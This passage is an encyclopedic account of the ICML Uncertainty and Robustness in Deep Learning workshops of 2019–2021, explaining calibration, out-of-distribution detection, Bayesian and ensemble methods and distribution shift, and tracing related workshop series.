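# The Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning workshop among machine learning robustness and safety venues

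## The UDL workshops of 2019 to 2021 and the terms they used

The Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning workshop (UDL) was a one-day meeting of machine learning researchers, held in 2019, 2020 and 2021 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's largest annual conferences. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on large sets of examples. Participants worked on two weaknesses of these networks: they can give wrong answers with high confidence, and they often perform worse on inputs unlike their training examples. Dan Hendrycks, who co-organised all three workshops, later co-wrote a research agenda for machine learning safety that covers both weaknesses.

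A conference workshop is a small meeting attached to a large one. Researchers propose topics, the conference chooses among the proposals, and the organisers invite speakers and issue a call for papers. ICML (2019) wanted its workshops to be "an informal forum" for emerging questions, and judged proposals partly on whether the topic was new and promising. Organisers have to name open problems in the call, and authors choose where to submit unfinished work, so calls and programmes are decent evidence of what a group of researchers cared about in a given year, but much weaker evidence of what the group found out.

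### A digit classifier, a cat and five terms

The organisers used the same example in every call. In ICML's *Uncertainty & Robustness in Deep Learning* (2019), they wrote that a network for classifying handwritten digits "may assign high confidence predictions to cat images". The network outputs ten numbers, one for each digit, which must add up to one, and it has no output for "not a digit". It could still express doubt about a cat by giving each digit 10%, but training only rewarded it for being right about digits and did not push it towards doubt on other images. Maksym Andriushchenko told the 2019 workshop that the problem is general. According to the abstract in the workshop book of ICML (2019), networks built from ReLUs, the most common simple unit in deep learning, almost always give high-confidence predictions far away from their training data.

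*Predictive uncertainty* is the model's own estimate of how likely its prediction is to be wrong. If a digit classifier gives a picture of a cat 97% for the digit 8, its predictive uncertainty is 3%, which is far too low for an image that isn't a digit. *Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its predictions are right. It is a property of many predictions taken together, so it can't be checked on a single one.

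*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The cat is an extreme case. A milder one would be digits from a country where people put a bar through the 7, which a robust network would still classify correctly. Because the cat is not a digit, the best a system can do is recognize that the input is unlike its training data, which is called *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*, and then decline to answer or call a human.

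*Adversarial robustness* is the extent to which a network keeps classifying inputs correctly when someone changes them on purpose to cause errors. For example, an attacker might alter the pixels in a picture of a 3 until the network classifies it as an 8, often so slightly that a person would not notice.

A network can have one of these properties without the others, though UDL's organisers thought the problems belonged in one workshop. A network trained on digits can be perfectly calibrated on digits and still assign high confidence to its predictions on pictures of cats, because the calibration test contained no cats. A detector that rejects every cat may accept a 3 altered to fool the classifier, since it looks much like any other 3. And a network that resists such alterations can still only classify a cat as one of the ten digits.

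### Measuring calibration

If a calibrated model makes 100 predictions, each with 95% confidence, about 95 of them should be right. If only 80 are right, the model's accuracy is 80% and it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

Real models state many different confidences, so researchers sort the predictions into bins first. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses M bins of equal width between 0 and 1 and summarises the result as the expected calibration error (ECE), a measure that goes back to a paper of 2015:

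$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of predictions, |B_m| is how many of them fall into bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of those that are right, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence. If the 100 predictions above, which all fall into one bin, are the whole test set, the ECE is 0.15. If they are 100 out of 1,000, and the other 900 are in bins with no gap, the ECE falls to 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015, even though the gap in their bin is unchanged. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* therefore also gives the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 in both cases.

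*Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) identifies the problem with binned measures such as ECE as their dependence on the number of bins. For example, if a model makes 50 predictions at 95% confidence and 50 at 65%, and gets 40 right in each group, its ECE could be 0.15 or zero. With ten bins, the two groups fall into separate bins, each with a 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.15. With a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the ECE is zero. Ten is a usual choice (*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses it throughout), but two ECE figures are only comparable if they use the same binning.

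Calibration also fails when the digit network is shown a cat. Every answer it gives is wrong, so a calibrated confidence would have to be 0%. But its confidence is the largest of ten probabilities that add up to one, so it can't be below 10%. Adjusting the confidences therefore can't calibrate the network on cats, and OOD detection needs either an extra output or a separate score. This is a fairly good reason for a workshop on calibration to cover unfamiliar inputs too.

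### The three editions

UDL first met on Friday 14 June 2019 in Long Beach, California, a year after the 2018 Uncertainty in Deep Learning workshop. The call the organisers mailed out for ICML (2019) listed them as Yixuan (Sharon) Li of Facebook AI, Balaji Lakshminarayanan of Google DeepMind, Dan Hendrycks of UC Berkeley, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University and Justin Gilmer of Google Brain. Li was about to join the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Hendrycks was still a doctoral student. Google and DeepMind paid for travel awards.

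In the first of five keynotes covered here, Max Welling presented a Bayesian method that learns a probability distribution over functions, and reported more robust uncertainty estimates than those of the methods it was compared with. Kilian Weinberger spoke on calibration and fairness, and argued that deep networks are typically badly miscalibrated but easy to fix. The claim that they are typically miscalibrated has since dated, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of image classifiers are both highly accurate and well calibrated. Weinberger also presented the result that calibration is compatible with equalising only one kind of error across population groups, such as the rate of false negatives. Suchi Saria discussed the safety challenges of black-box predictors and ways of "failure proofing" them, and Dawn Song discussed adversarial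 machine learning. Terrance Boult talked about open-set recognition, the task of classifying known categories while rejecting unknown ones, and described an attack that defeats OpenMax, the first open-set method for deep networks built by Boult's own group. This talk connected the workshop's two topics, uncertainty and robustness, most directly, because it showed that an opponent can fool a system designed to catch unfamiliar inputs.

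All the keynote speakers except Saria then sat on a panel, which Dietterich moderated. Three of the six contributed talks were on Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over their weights instead of one value for each. The ICML workshop book names 45 presenters in the session of short spotlight talks but has no full list of UDL papers, so the size of the first edition is uncertain, though about fifty papers is a reasonable guess.

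At the same time as UDL, ICML ran a workshop on the security and privacy of machine learning, with Song among its organisers, and another on generalization in deep learning. One of UDL's contributed talks, on detecting when a model is extrapolating, was also a poster at the generalization workshop, so presenting work at UDL did not mean identifying only with that workshop.

The second edition took place online on Friday 17 July 2020, during the pandemic. Jasper Snoek, a researcher at Google Brain, replaced Gilmer as an organiser, and Gilmer returned as a keynote speaker. The programme in ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning Workshop (UDL)* lists four other keynotes, by Matthias Hein, Finale Doshi-Velez (on how to be Bayesian in deep learning), Percy Liang (on trade-offs between robustness and accuracy) and Raquel Urtasun (on self-driving). An hour-long panel followed Liang's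 talk, but the programme does not list the panellists.

That programme lists 140 papers, the most of any edition with a full list, but the bar for acceptance was low by design. *Call for Papers* (2020) asked for four-page papers, allowed work that was under review elsewhere or recently published, and said that papers would not appear in any official proceedings. Reviewers assessed every submission on its technical content, but they had 16 days between the deadline and the notices of acceptance. The total therefore measures how many groups of authors thought this audience worth addressing. Six of the papers got ten-minute talks and eight got five-minute ones, all recorded in advance and without live questions. Each paper had its own video call for the poster session.

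The third edition, online again on Friday 23 July 2021, had seven organisers. Silvia Chiappa of DeepMind and Sebastian Nowozin of Microsoft Research joined Lakshminarayanan (by then at Google Brain), Hendrycks, Li, Snoek and Dietterich, according to ICML's *Uncertainty & Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021). The organisers' list of *Accepted Papers* has 108 entries.

Scale was a new theme among the invited talks. Dustin Tran's talk was titled "Uncertainty Modeling from 50M to 1B". Alec Radford spoke on generalization and robustness in CLIP, OpenAI's model that learned from images paired with text and can sort pictures into categories described in words. CLIP doesn't quite fit the cat example, since a user can add "a photo of a cat" to the list of possible answers. Inputs can still be unfamiliar, because someone still has to choose the list, but what counts as unfamiliar changes. The other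 invited speakers were Shiori Sagawa on methods and benchmarks for distribution shift, Nazneen Rajani on evaluating language models and Jinwoo Shin on novelty detection. Dietterich again moderated the panel, this time with Chelsea Finn, Kamalika Chaudhuri, Yarin Gal and Uri Shalit.

In the 2021 *Tentative schedule in EST (subject to change)*, the organisers sorted the posters into four virtual rooms, two for "Uncertainty" and two for "Robustness". Sorting posters is a matter of convenience, and people could move between the rooms, but after three years the organisers could still divide the papers by the two terms in the workshop's title. The contributed talks were more mixed. Three were about Bayesian networks and ensembles and three were about OOD detection, but one of the Bayesian talks was about whether Bayesian neural networks are intrinsically good at OOD detection.

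### How the calls changed

Much of the call stayed the same from year to year, but its opening sentence changed. In 2019, the abstract for ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* workshop opened with a growing interest in "rectifying deep neural network vulnerabilities". In 2020 the organisers replaced "vulnerabilities", which suggests an attacker, with "instabilities", which can arise without one. In 2021 they wrote of ensuring that deep learning systems are "robust and reliable".

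The topic lists changed in the same way. In 2019, "Security" was a separate topic, and the organisers asked for methods against "adversarial and non-adversarial corruptions", distinguishing corruptions by whether an attacker was involved. *Call for Papers* (Lakshminarayanan, 2020) omitted "Security" and listed adversarial change among the shifts that a model should generalise across, along with changes of time, place, hardware and image quality. The organisers also invited work on connections between adversarial robustness and generalisation to unfamiliar data. They added benchmark datasets and protocols as a separate research area, which suggests that by 2020 they saw the lack of agreed tests as part of the problem.

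The paper titles give a crude check on whether authors followed the calls for papers. In 2020, 15 of the 140 titles contain "adversarial" or "attack", and 13 contain "out-of-distribution" or its abbreviation. In 2021, 7 of the 108 titles are in the first group and 19 are in the second. This shift is in the same direction as the calls, but titles are a poor guide to content, and authors with an attack to present could submit to security workshops instead.

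In 2021 the organisers added causality. They wanted to guide learning towards the "underlying causal mechanisms" in the data. The idea was that a model that has learned why a picture shows a 7 will cope better with a new scanner than one that has learned the grain of the paper. On the workshop's own site, they described the aim as "improving robustness and generalization". On ICML's page for the workshop, *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, they made the much stronger claim that causal mechanisms "can guarantee robustness" under distribution shift.

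The wording of the workshop's stated purpose also changed in 2021. In 2019 and 2020 the purpose was to have models "reliably predict" in an open environment, meaning one where inputs of any kind may arrive. In 2021 it was to have them "safely deployed" there. This appears to be a change of vocabulary more than of programme, though the organisers may have intended a turn towards AI safety. The 2021 topic list is almost the same as the year before and has no entry on safety, and Saria had already given a keynote with "safety" in its title in 2019. The self-driving cars and medical diagnosis systems mentioned in every call were safety applications in the ordinary engineering sense.

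UDL did not meet at ICML again after 2021. The organisers posted no notice of another edition on that year's site, and there is no record of why the series ended.

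## Predictive uncertainty and the Bayesian Deep Learning workshops

The Bayesian researchers who gave half of the contributed talks at the first UDL already had their own workshop series, Bayesian Deep Learning (BDL), which began in 2016 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), another of the field's largest conferences. BDL's organisers wanted to make a theory of how to calculate uncertainty work in deep networks, whereas UDL's started from failures, such as confident predictions about cats, and were interested in any method that reduced them.

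### Averaging the predictions of many networks

Training an ordinary network produces one value for each weight. Many other settings of the weights would fit the training digits about as well, though, and they may disagree about a cat. A Bayesian neural network makes use of that disagreement. The researcher first chooses a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that ignores the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data D to give a posterior, p(θ | D), which is high for weights θ that fit the data and were plausible beforehand. The prediction for an input x is the average of all the possible networks' predictions, weighted by the posterior:

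$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s)$$

In practice, one draws S settings of the weights from the posterior and averages their predictions, as in the sum on the right. Suppose S is 3 and the input is the cat. The first network gives 96% to the digit 8, the second gives 96% to 3 and the third gives 96% to 5. The average gives no digit more than about 32%. On a clear picture of an 8, all three networks give 96% to 8, and so does the average.

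Disagreement of this kind is *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data can reduce. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes it from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is ambiguity in the input itself. If a smudged digit could be a 3 or an 8, every network may split its probability evenly between the two, and training on more digits won't resolve the ambiguity.

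Nobody can calculate the integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so every Bayesian neural network in use relies on an approximation. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, fitted to it as closely as possible. In the common *mean-field* version, each weight gets its own independent bell curve. Monte Carlo dropout, which is easier to set up, switches off random parts of one trained network, makes a prediction, repeats this many times, and averages the predictions.

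To build a *deep ensemble*, a researcher trains perhaps ten networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and averages their predictions. The calculation is the sum above, but the weights come from separate training runs and the method has no Bayesian derivation. There is no prior, and nothing ensures that the runs represent the plausible weights in the right proportions. The method depends on the networks differing, and they may not differ much. In a poster abstract on the 2021 page of NeurIPS's *Bayesian Deep Learning* workshop, Lee Zamparo and colleagues reported that diversity falls rapidly at the start of training and that longer training doesn't restore it. An ensemble of ten networks also needs ten times the storage and computation of one.

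### The BDL workshops and the 2018 Uncertainty in Deep Learning workshop

The first Bayesian Deep Learning (BDL) workshop, held at NIPS in 2016, was partly a revival of work from the 1990s, when Radford Neal, David MacKay, and Peter Dayan and colleagues developed Bayesian tools for neural networks. According to the workshop's abstract, these tools did not adapt to new needs such as very large datasets "and were consequently forgotten". The programme included a tribute talk on MacKay's work. The NIPS (2016) workshop book lists the organisers as Yarin Gal, Christos Louizos, Zoubin Ghahramani, Kevin Murphy and Max Welling. Gal and Ghahramani had given dropout its Bayesian interpretation, and Welling had co-written several of the methods for approximating the posterior.

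Uncertainty was only part of the subject of NeurIPS's *Bayesian Deep Learning* workshop. The organisers also wanted to use deep learning inside Bayesian models, and the five themes for 2017 included generative models and information theory. The list of 15 topics included "Model uncertainty in deep learning" but not calibration, unfamiliar inputs or distribution shift.

The *Bayesian Deep Learning* workshop at NeurIPS grew quickly. In 2017 it received 75 submissions, almost twice as many as the year before. On its 2018 page, the organisers described it as the second largest workshop at NIPS over the previous couple of years, without saying whether they were counting papers or people. Its 2019 poster session had 107 named presenters. When UDL began, anyone with a paper on uncertainty in neural networks could already take it to a large annual meeting.

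The 2018 Uncertainty in Deep Learning workshop came between the two series. It took place on 10 August at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), a smaller meeting with a long history of work on probabilistic methods. The organisers were Andrew Wilson of Cornell, Balaji Lakshminarayanan of DeepMind, Dustin Tran of Columbia and Google, and Matt Hoffman of Google (UAI, 2018). They welcomed "Bayesian and classical approaches", and their topics included calibration and robustness to distribution shift, which were missing from BDL's list.

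The programme was still close to BDL's. Ghahramani gave the last invited talk and co-wrote two of the 26 accepted papers listed in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, and Welling co-wrote a third. Most of the titles are about probabilistic models and inference, and only one is about adversarial training. But the schedule in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* also includes talks on calibration, on when to trust a classifier, and on "Robustness, Uncertainty, and Safety" in reinforcement learning.

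A biography for a later lecture, *Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning* by Lakshminarayanan, Tran and Snoek, lists the 2018 meeting under UDL's name, as the first of the series. That description fits the meeting's topics better than its organisers, since only Lakshminarayanan went on to organise UDL in 2019.

### Confidence far from the training data

UDL's ICML 2019 call for papers listed "Probabilistic (Bayesian and non-Bayesian) neural networks" as one of eight topics. Most of the others were about how a model handles inputs it was not prepared for, so authors had a reason to test a method on such inputs, however the method was derived.

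Andriushchenko, Matthias Hein and Julian Bitterwolf traced the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from their training data to the way these networks are built. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of such units consists of linear pieces. If you move away from the data in a straight line, you eventually enter a last piece and never leave it. From then on, the network's raw score for each class (its *logit*, z) changes by a fixed amount per unit of distance. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities and gives the top class k the confidence

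$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-(z_k - z_j)}}$$

The gaps between the top logit and the others grow in proportion to distance, so every term in the sum shrinks towards zero and the confidence tends to 1. With two classes and a gap that starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the gap is 1 at distance 2 and confidence is 0.73. At distance 10, the gap is 5 and confidence is 0.993. Confidence does not tend to 1 in directions where two classes tie for the top logit.

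*Temperature scaling*, a common repair for overconfidence, divides all the logits by one number chosen using held-out data. Dividing by 2 lowers confidence in the example to 0.92 at distance 10, but it is back at 0.993 by distance 20, so scaling only delays the problem. Averaging over weights can do better, as long as the networks disagree. If networks with 80% of the posterior probability favour a 3 in some direction and the rest favour an 8, the averaged confidence settles near 80%. An ensemble whose members all favour the 3 ends up as confident as a single network.

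The proof concerns unlimited distance from the data, but pixels have a maximum brightness, so the proof alone doesn't explain the confident prediction about a cat. For bounded inputs, Andriushchenko and colleagues proposed a training method that enforces low confidence away from the data. According to the abstract in the ICML workshop book, the method was surprisingly effective and left test error on the original task about the same.

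### Two results on Bayesian approximations

Andrew Foong's talk showed that mean-field variational inference fails to give calibrated uncertainty in gaps between regions of data, which can lead to "catastrophically overconfident predictions" on unfamiliar data. For example, if a network learns a curve from measurements at 0 to 10 degrees and at 20 to 30 degrees, its error bars should widen between 10 and 20, where many different curves would fit. A rough intuition is that the curve can change in the gap and still fit both ends only if several weights change together to compensate for one another. Mean-field inference can't represent these joint changes because it gives each weight an independent bell-shaped distribution. To keep the fit, those distributions have to become narrow, which removes the variation in the gap.

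This matters in active learning, where a program decides which measurement to take next. If its model is confident about the gap, the program won't measure there. Foong found that the linearised Laplace approximation handled the gaps much better in small networks. This older technique fits one bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights and can represent how they vary together.

Jiayu Yao's talk was about the tests that researchers used to choose between such approximations. Yao and colleagues compared ten inference methods for Bayesian neural networks on regression and classification tasks. They found that common measures could be misleading, including test log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answers. If all the test measurements come from the same two temperature ranges as the training data, absurdly narrow error bars at 15 degrees,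 in the gap between those ranges, don't lower a model's score. Yao and colleagues also found that methods designed to capture more of the posterior's structure did not necessarily approximate it well. The two talks make a good case for testing on data from outside the training range, and both came from people working on Bayesian networks rather than from outside critics.

### Calibration under shift

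Ovadia and colleagues ran the largest comparison. Yaniv Ovadia gave a spotlight talk at UDL in 2019, probably on this paper, which came out the same month, though the programme doesn't list the spotlight titles. The paper is connected to UDL in any case, because Lakshminarayanan, Jasper Snoek and Sebastian Nowozin, among others, co-wrote it, and all three organised UDL at some point.

Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on images, text and advertising records, then measured accuracy and calibration as the test data moved further from the training data. For CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger pictures in 1,000 categories), they used 16 kinds of image damage, such as blur, at five strengths each. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) they reported. The upper quartile is the ECE that a method exceeded on the worst quarter of the damaged test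 sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | no result | no result |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
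| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling, dropout and the ensemble have similar median errors. They differ more on heavily damaged images, where the error is 18 percentage points for temperature scaling and 11 for the ensemble. Temperature scaling works well on undamaged images, but the temperature that corrects overconfidence on them is too low for blurred ones. All the methods get worse as the shift increases.

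Having a Bayesian derivation didn't reliably predict how well a method performed. The ensemble, which has no such derivation, usually did best. Dropout and last-layer variational inference both have one, but dropout did well while last-layer variational inference was hardly better than a single network. The ensemble's advantage didn't come from its size, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better under medium or heavy shift. Most of the gain came from the first five networks, which somewhat reduces the computation the method needs.

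There were exceptions. On handwritten digits, variational inference was the least accurate method on the ordinary test set but the best by a wide margin once the digits were heavily rotated or shifted. The researchers could not get it to work on ImageNet, and they warned that rankings on digits did not carry over to other datasets. On the advertising data, the ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, slightly worse than the single network's 0.097, but its Brier score was better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened, so it penalises vague predictions as well as miscalibrated ones. On ImageNet, dropout was better calibrated than a single network but had a worse Brier score.

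The most discouraging results came from DNA sequences. The classifiers learned ten classes of bacteria and were then tested on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar classes. Even with the best method, which averaged ten networks, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right. This ensemble did better than a single network, but it would still be wrong far too often to be relied on to recognise new bacteria.

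Lakshminarayanan co-invented deep ensembles, the winning method, so the authors were not neutral. But they published their code and the models' predictions, so others can check the ranking. They left out specialised detectors of unfamiliar inputs, saying a fair comparison would be difficult.

### The Bayesian reply and the "evaluation crisis"

A defender of Bayesian methods can answer that the 2019 results count against particular approximations, not Bayesian inference itself. Foong's result supports this, since the better method was also Bayesian. The defender can also count ensembles as Bayesian. Each training run ends at a different set of weights that fits the data, so ten runs are a crude sample of plausible networks, perhaps a better one than a mean-field distribution centred on a single solution. The third UDL included a talk by Francesco D'Angelo titled "Repulsive Deep Ensembles are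 Bayesian", and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues grouped ensembles with Bayesian networks as methods that average predictions.

This reply seems right about why ensembles work, but it is less convincing as a reason to prefer methods with a Bayesian derivation, because people who deploy a network have to use some approximation and need to know which one fails least. An exact posterior might not be enough either. If all the weights that fit the digits confidently classify the cat as an 8, their average will be confident too, unless the prior favoured networks that give different answers.

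BDL's organisers made a similar complaint that year, writing that their own field was "facing an evaluation crisis" because most papers tested uncertainty only on CIFAR and MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and ignored the needs of real applications. Ovadia and colleagues' results show why this was a problem, because a researcher who had tested only on MNIST would have picked variational inference.

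To address this, the organisers invited people who used the methods and worked with two competitions. The Shifts Challenge tested robustness and uncertainty on real-world distribution shift, including in weather prediction. The other competition, on approximate Bayesian inference, judged methods by how closely their predictions matched those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that serves as the gold standard. Yashvir Grewal and Thang Bui led that competition for a time by making the members of a deep ensemble more diverse, which fits the Bayesian account of ensembles rather well. BDL thus accommodated both a practical and a theoretical standard of success.

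It is less clear how much the programme changed. Judging by the titles on the NeurIPS page, two of the seven invited talks were about specific applications: avoiding spacecraft collisions and operating particle accelerators. Real-world applications had also been the main theme in 2018, three years before the organisers described the crisis.

### People at both workshops

In 2021 UDL had seven organisers and BDL had nine, with no overlap. Each list included a different person with the surname Li. Yixuan (Sharon) Li organised all three UDL workshops. Yingzhen Li spoke at the 2018 Uncertainty in Deep Learning workshop and at BDL in 2019, and joined BDL's organisers in 2021.

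The two groups had separate committees but shared people and papers. Welling, a founder of BDL, gave UDL's first keynote, and Gal, another founder, sat on its 2021 panel. Snoek was an invited speaker at BDL in 2019, a few months before becoming a UDL organiser. Chelsea Finn also spoke at BDL that year and later joined Gal on the UDL panel. Wilson, who had the most connections, organised the 2018 workshop with Lakshminarayanan, co-wrote a Bayesian paper for a contributed talk at UDL in 2019 and helped to organise BDL in 2021. Both workshops had a poster in 2021 on uncertainty in deep learning for free-electron lasers, under slightly different titles.

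### Where this work meets now

By 2025 the organisers of uncertainty workshops were asking about *foundation models*, large models that people adapt to many tasks, and especially about *hallucinations*, fluent statements with no basis in fact. The workshop *Quantify Uncertainty and Hallucination in Foundation Models*, held at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in Singapore on 27 April 2025, covered both. Its organisers included Yixuan Li, from UDL, and Emtiyaz Khan, who had given the opening invited talk at BDL in 2021. Their questions included how to detect hallucinations without making a model less creative, and how to explain its uncertainty to non-expert users (ICLR, 2025).

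Language models make the old measurements harder to apply. The digit network has ten possible answers, and its confidence in each is a single number. A language model assigns probabilities to words, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give 40% to "Paris", 35% to "It is Paris" and 20% to "The capital is Paris". No single reply has half of the probability, although the model gives 95% to the same fact. Researchers have to decide which replies count as the same answer before they can measure calibration. Ensembles are also less attractive for large language models, because few groups can afford to train one five times.

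In 2026 the subject had no single home. Call after call went out for workshops on some part of it:

- At ICML, ICML's *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* (2026) covered systems that use tools and work in several stages, where an error at one stage can affect all the later ones.
- At EMNLP, a conference on language processing, the organisers scheduled ACL's *The 3rd Workshop on Uncertainty-Aware NLP @ EMNLP 2026* (2026) for 29 October in Budapest, with calibration and hallucination detection among its topics.
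- For the European Conference on Computer Vision, Pilzer (2026), in *ECCV2026 workshop on uncertainty quantification*, announced a fifth edition, so this series has already outlasted UDL.

The broadest of the 2026 calls, EIML's *2nd Workshop on Epistemic Intelligence in Machine Learning* (2026), also at ICML, is closest to UDL's original combination of topics. It attributes distribution shift, adversarial manipulation, hallucinations and misalignment to one difficulty, "operating reliably under incomplete information". It also lists AI safety as a separate topic, which UDL's organisers never did.

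## Robustness to distribution shift and the workshops devoted to it

Good uncertainty estimates help people decide when to distrust a model, but they don't improve its answers. UDL's other aim was to keep those answers accurate when the data change. How far this is possible depends on what has changed, and researchers usually distinguish three cases.

### Covariate, label and subpopulation shift

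A classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an input x. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but p(y | x) doesn't. For instance, a hospital might begin to see older patients, while the same symptoms at the same age still indicate the same disease. If a model had learned p(y | x) exactly, its estimates would remain correct for every patient. Real models only approximate it, usually least well where they had few training examples, so their accuracy can fall when the inputs shift.

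Under *label shift*, some labels become more or less common, but the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x | y), stays the same. An outbreak, for example, makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms, which is enough to make even a perfect model wrong. Suppose that 10% of patients have the disease and a calibrated model gives one patient a 50% chance of having it. The odds were 1 to 9 before considering the symptoms and 1 to 1 after, so the symptoms multiplied the odds by nine. If prevalence rises to 50%, the odds start at 1 to 1 and the same symptoms raise them to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, but the model still gives 50%.

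The correction multiplies each old probability by the ratio of the label's new frequency to its old one, then rescales so that the results add up to one:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{w(y)\, p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} w(y')\, p_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)}, \qquad w(y) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

In the example, w is 5 for "ill" and about 0.56 for "healthy", so the probability of illness is 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.28), or 90%. This correction doesn't require retraining the model, but it does require the new prevalence, which can sometimes be estimated without new diagnoses. If a classifier flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, it flags 17% of all patients when prevalence is 10% and 45% when prevalence is 50%. A hospital that sees the share rise to 45% can therefore infer that prevalence is now 50%. ICML's list of UDL papers for 2020 includes a poster on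 this kind of estimation by Saurabh Garg, Yifan Wu, Sivaraman Balakrishnan and Zachary Lipton. The method depends on p(x | y) staying fixed, though. If a new scanner makes healthy patients look ill, the share of flagged patients also rises, and the same calculation gives the wrong prevalence.

Under *subpopulation shift*, the groups in the data stay the same but their proportions change. Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients in one group and 60% in another. If the second group grows from a tenth of the patients to half, overall accuracy falls from 91.5% to 77.5%, even though the model and its accuracy on each group stay the same.

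The cat in UDL's standard example fits none of these descriptions, because the digit network has no correct label for it. UDL's organisers instead sorted shifts by cause, such as time, place or hardware. The cause alone doesn't show which of the probabilities has changed, and so whether a correction like the one above would work.

### Robustness workshops before and alongside UDL

Three years before UDL, ICML hosted a workshop with a similar combination of topics. Steinhardt (2016), in *CfP*, announced Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild for 23 June 2016 in New York, with three themes: robustness to novel or hostile inputs, adaptation to a changed environment, and monitoring by humans. Thomas Dietterich, who later helped organise every UDL, was one of Jacob Steinhardt's co-organisers. Two others came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with long-term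 risks from AI.

A second edition, with 29 papers, followed at NIPS that December, co-sponsored by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. One of the three themes of the 2017 edition of ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* was "awareness", meaning that a system should notice when its environment has changed or when it may be miscalibrated. The ICML call therefore covered adversaries, distribution shift and calibration two years before UDL. UDL's organisers kept to deep networks, whereas the organisers of the earlier workshop also wanted game theorists and cognitive scientists to take part.

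The two workshops that met alongside the first UDL at ICML 2019 each covered part of robustness. The organisers of *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* wanted agreement on how to define attacks, and their topics included adversarial examples, model stealing and training data poisoning. None of the 33 poster titles mentions uncertainty, calibration or distribution shift. The call for *Understanding and Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* listed distribution shift as one of seven research areas, but not uncertainty. Of the three workshops, UDL was the obvious place for a paper on whether a model can detect a shift in its data.

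ICLR's robustness workshops began closer to security. Nicolas Papernot and Florian Tramèr led the organisers of *Towards Trustworthy ML*, held online on 26 April 2020. The organisers complained that researchers spent too much effort on the "toy" problem of tiny changes to an image within a fixed mathematical limit, and asked for work on real targets such as malware detectors. They also suggested that a classifier under attack need not always be right if it can fail gracefully, for example by answering "don't know". This idea is close to UDL's interest in uncertainty, and Dan Hendrycks was on the workshop's programme committee.

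ICLR held two such workshops on 7 May 2021. Di Jin, Eric Wong, Aditi Raghunathan and six others organised *Robust and reliable machine learning in the real world*, which had talks on legal liability for attacks and on the link between calibration and performance in new domains. Its call for papers listed real-world distribution shifts and uncertainty estimation as separate topics, so it overlapped heavily with UDL's. The seven organisers of *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, among them Dawn Song, set out to connect people who study worst-case attacks with people who design safety constraints, such as a rule that a self-driving car must not hit pedestrians.

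Researchers in adversarial machine learning probably saw UDL more as a related meeting than as one of their own, though the only evidence here is a little from other organisers' lists of related events. The organisers of an adversarial robustness workshop at the International Conference on Computer Vision, ICCV (2021), listed that year's UDL. ICLR's *Related Workshops* (2023) leaves UDL out. Its eight entries are mostly on security and include the 2019 and 2020 workshops above.

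### Does ordinary accuracy bring robustness?

Posters 16 and 17 at the second UDL gave conflicting answers to this question. Both used image classifiers trained on ImageNet.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 existing models under 213 conditions. They separated *synthetic* shifts, made by adding blur or an attack to existing images, from *natural* shifts, which use unmodified images from a new source. One natural shift is ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Every model did worse on it than on the original test set.

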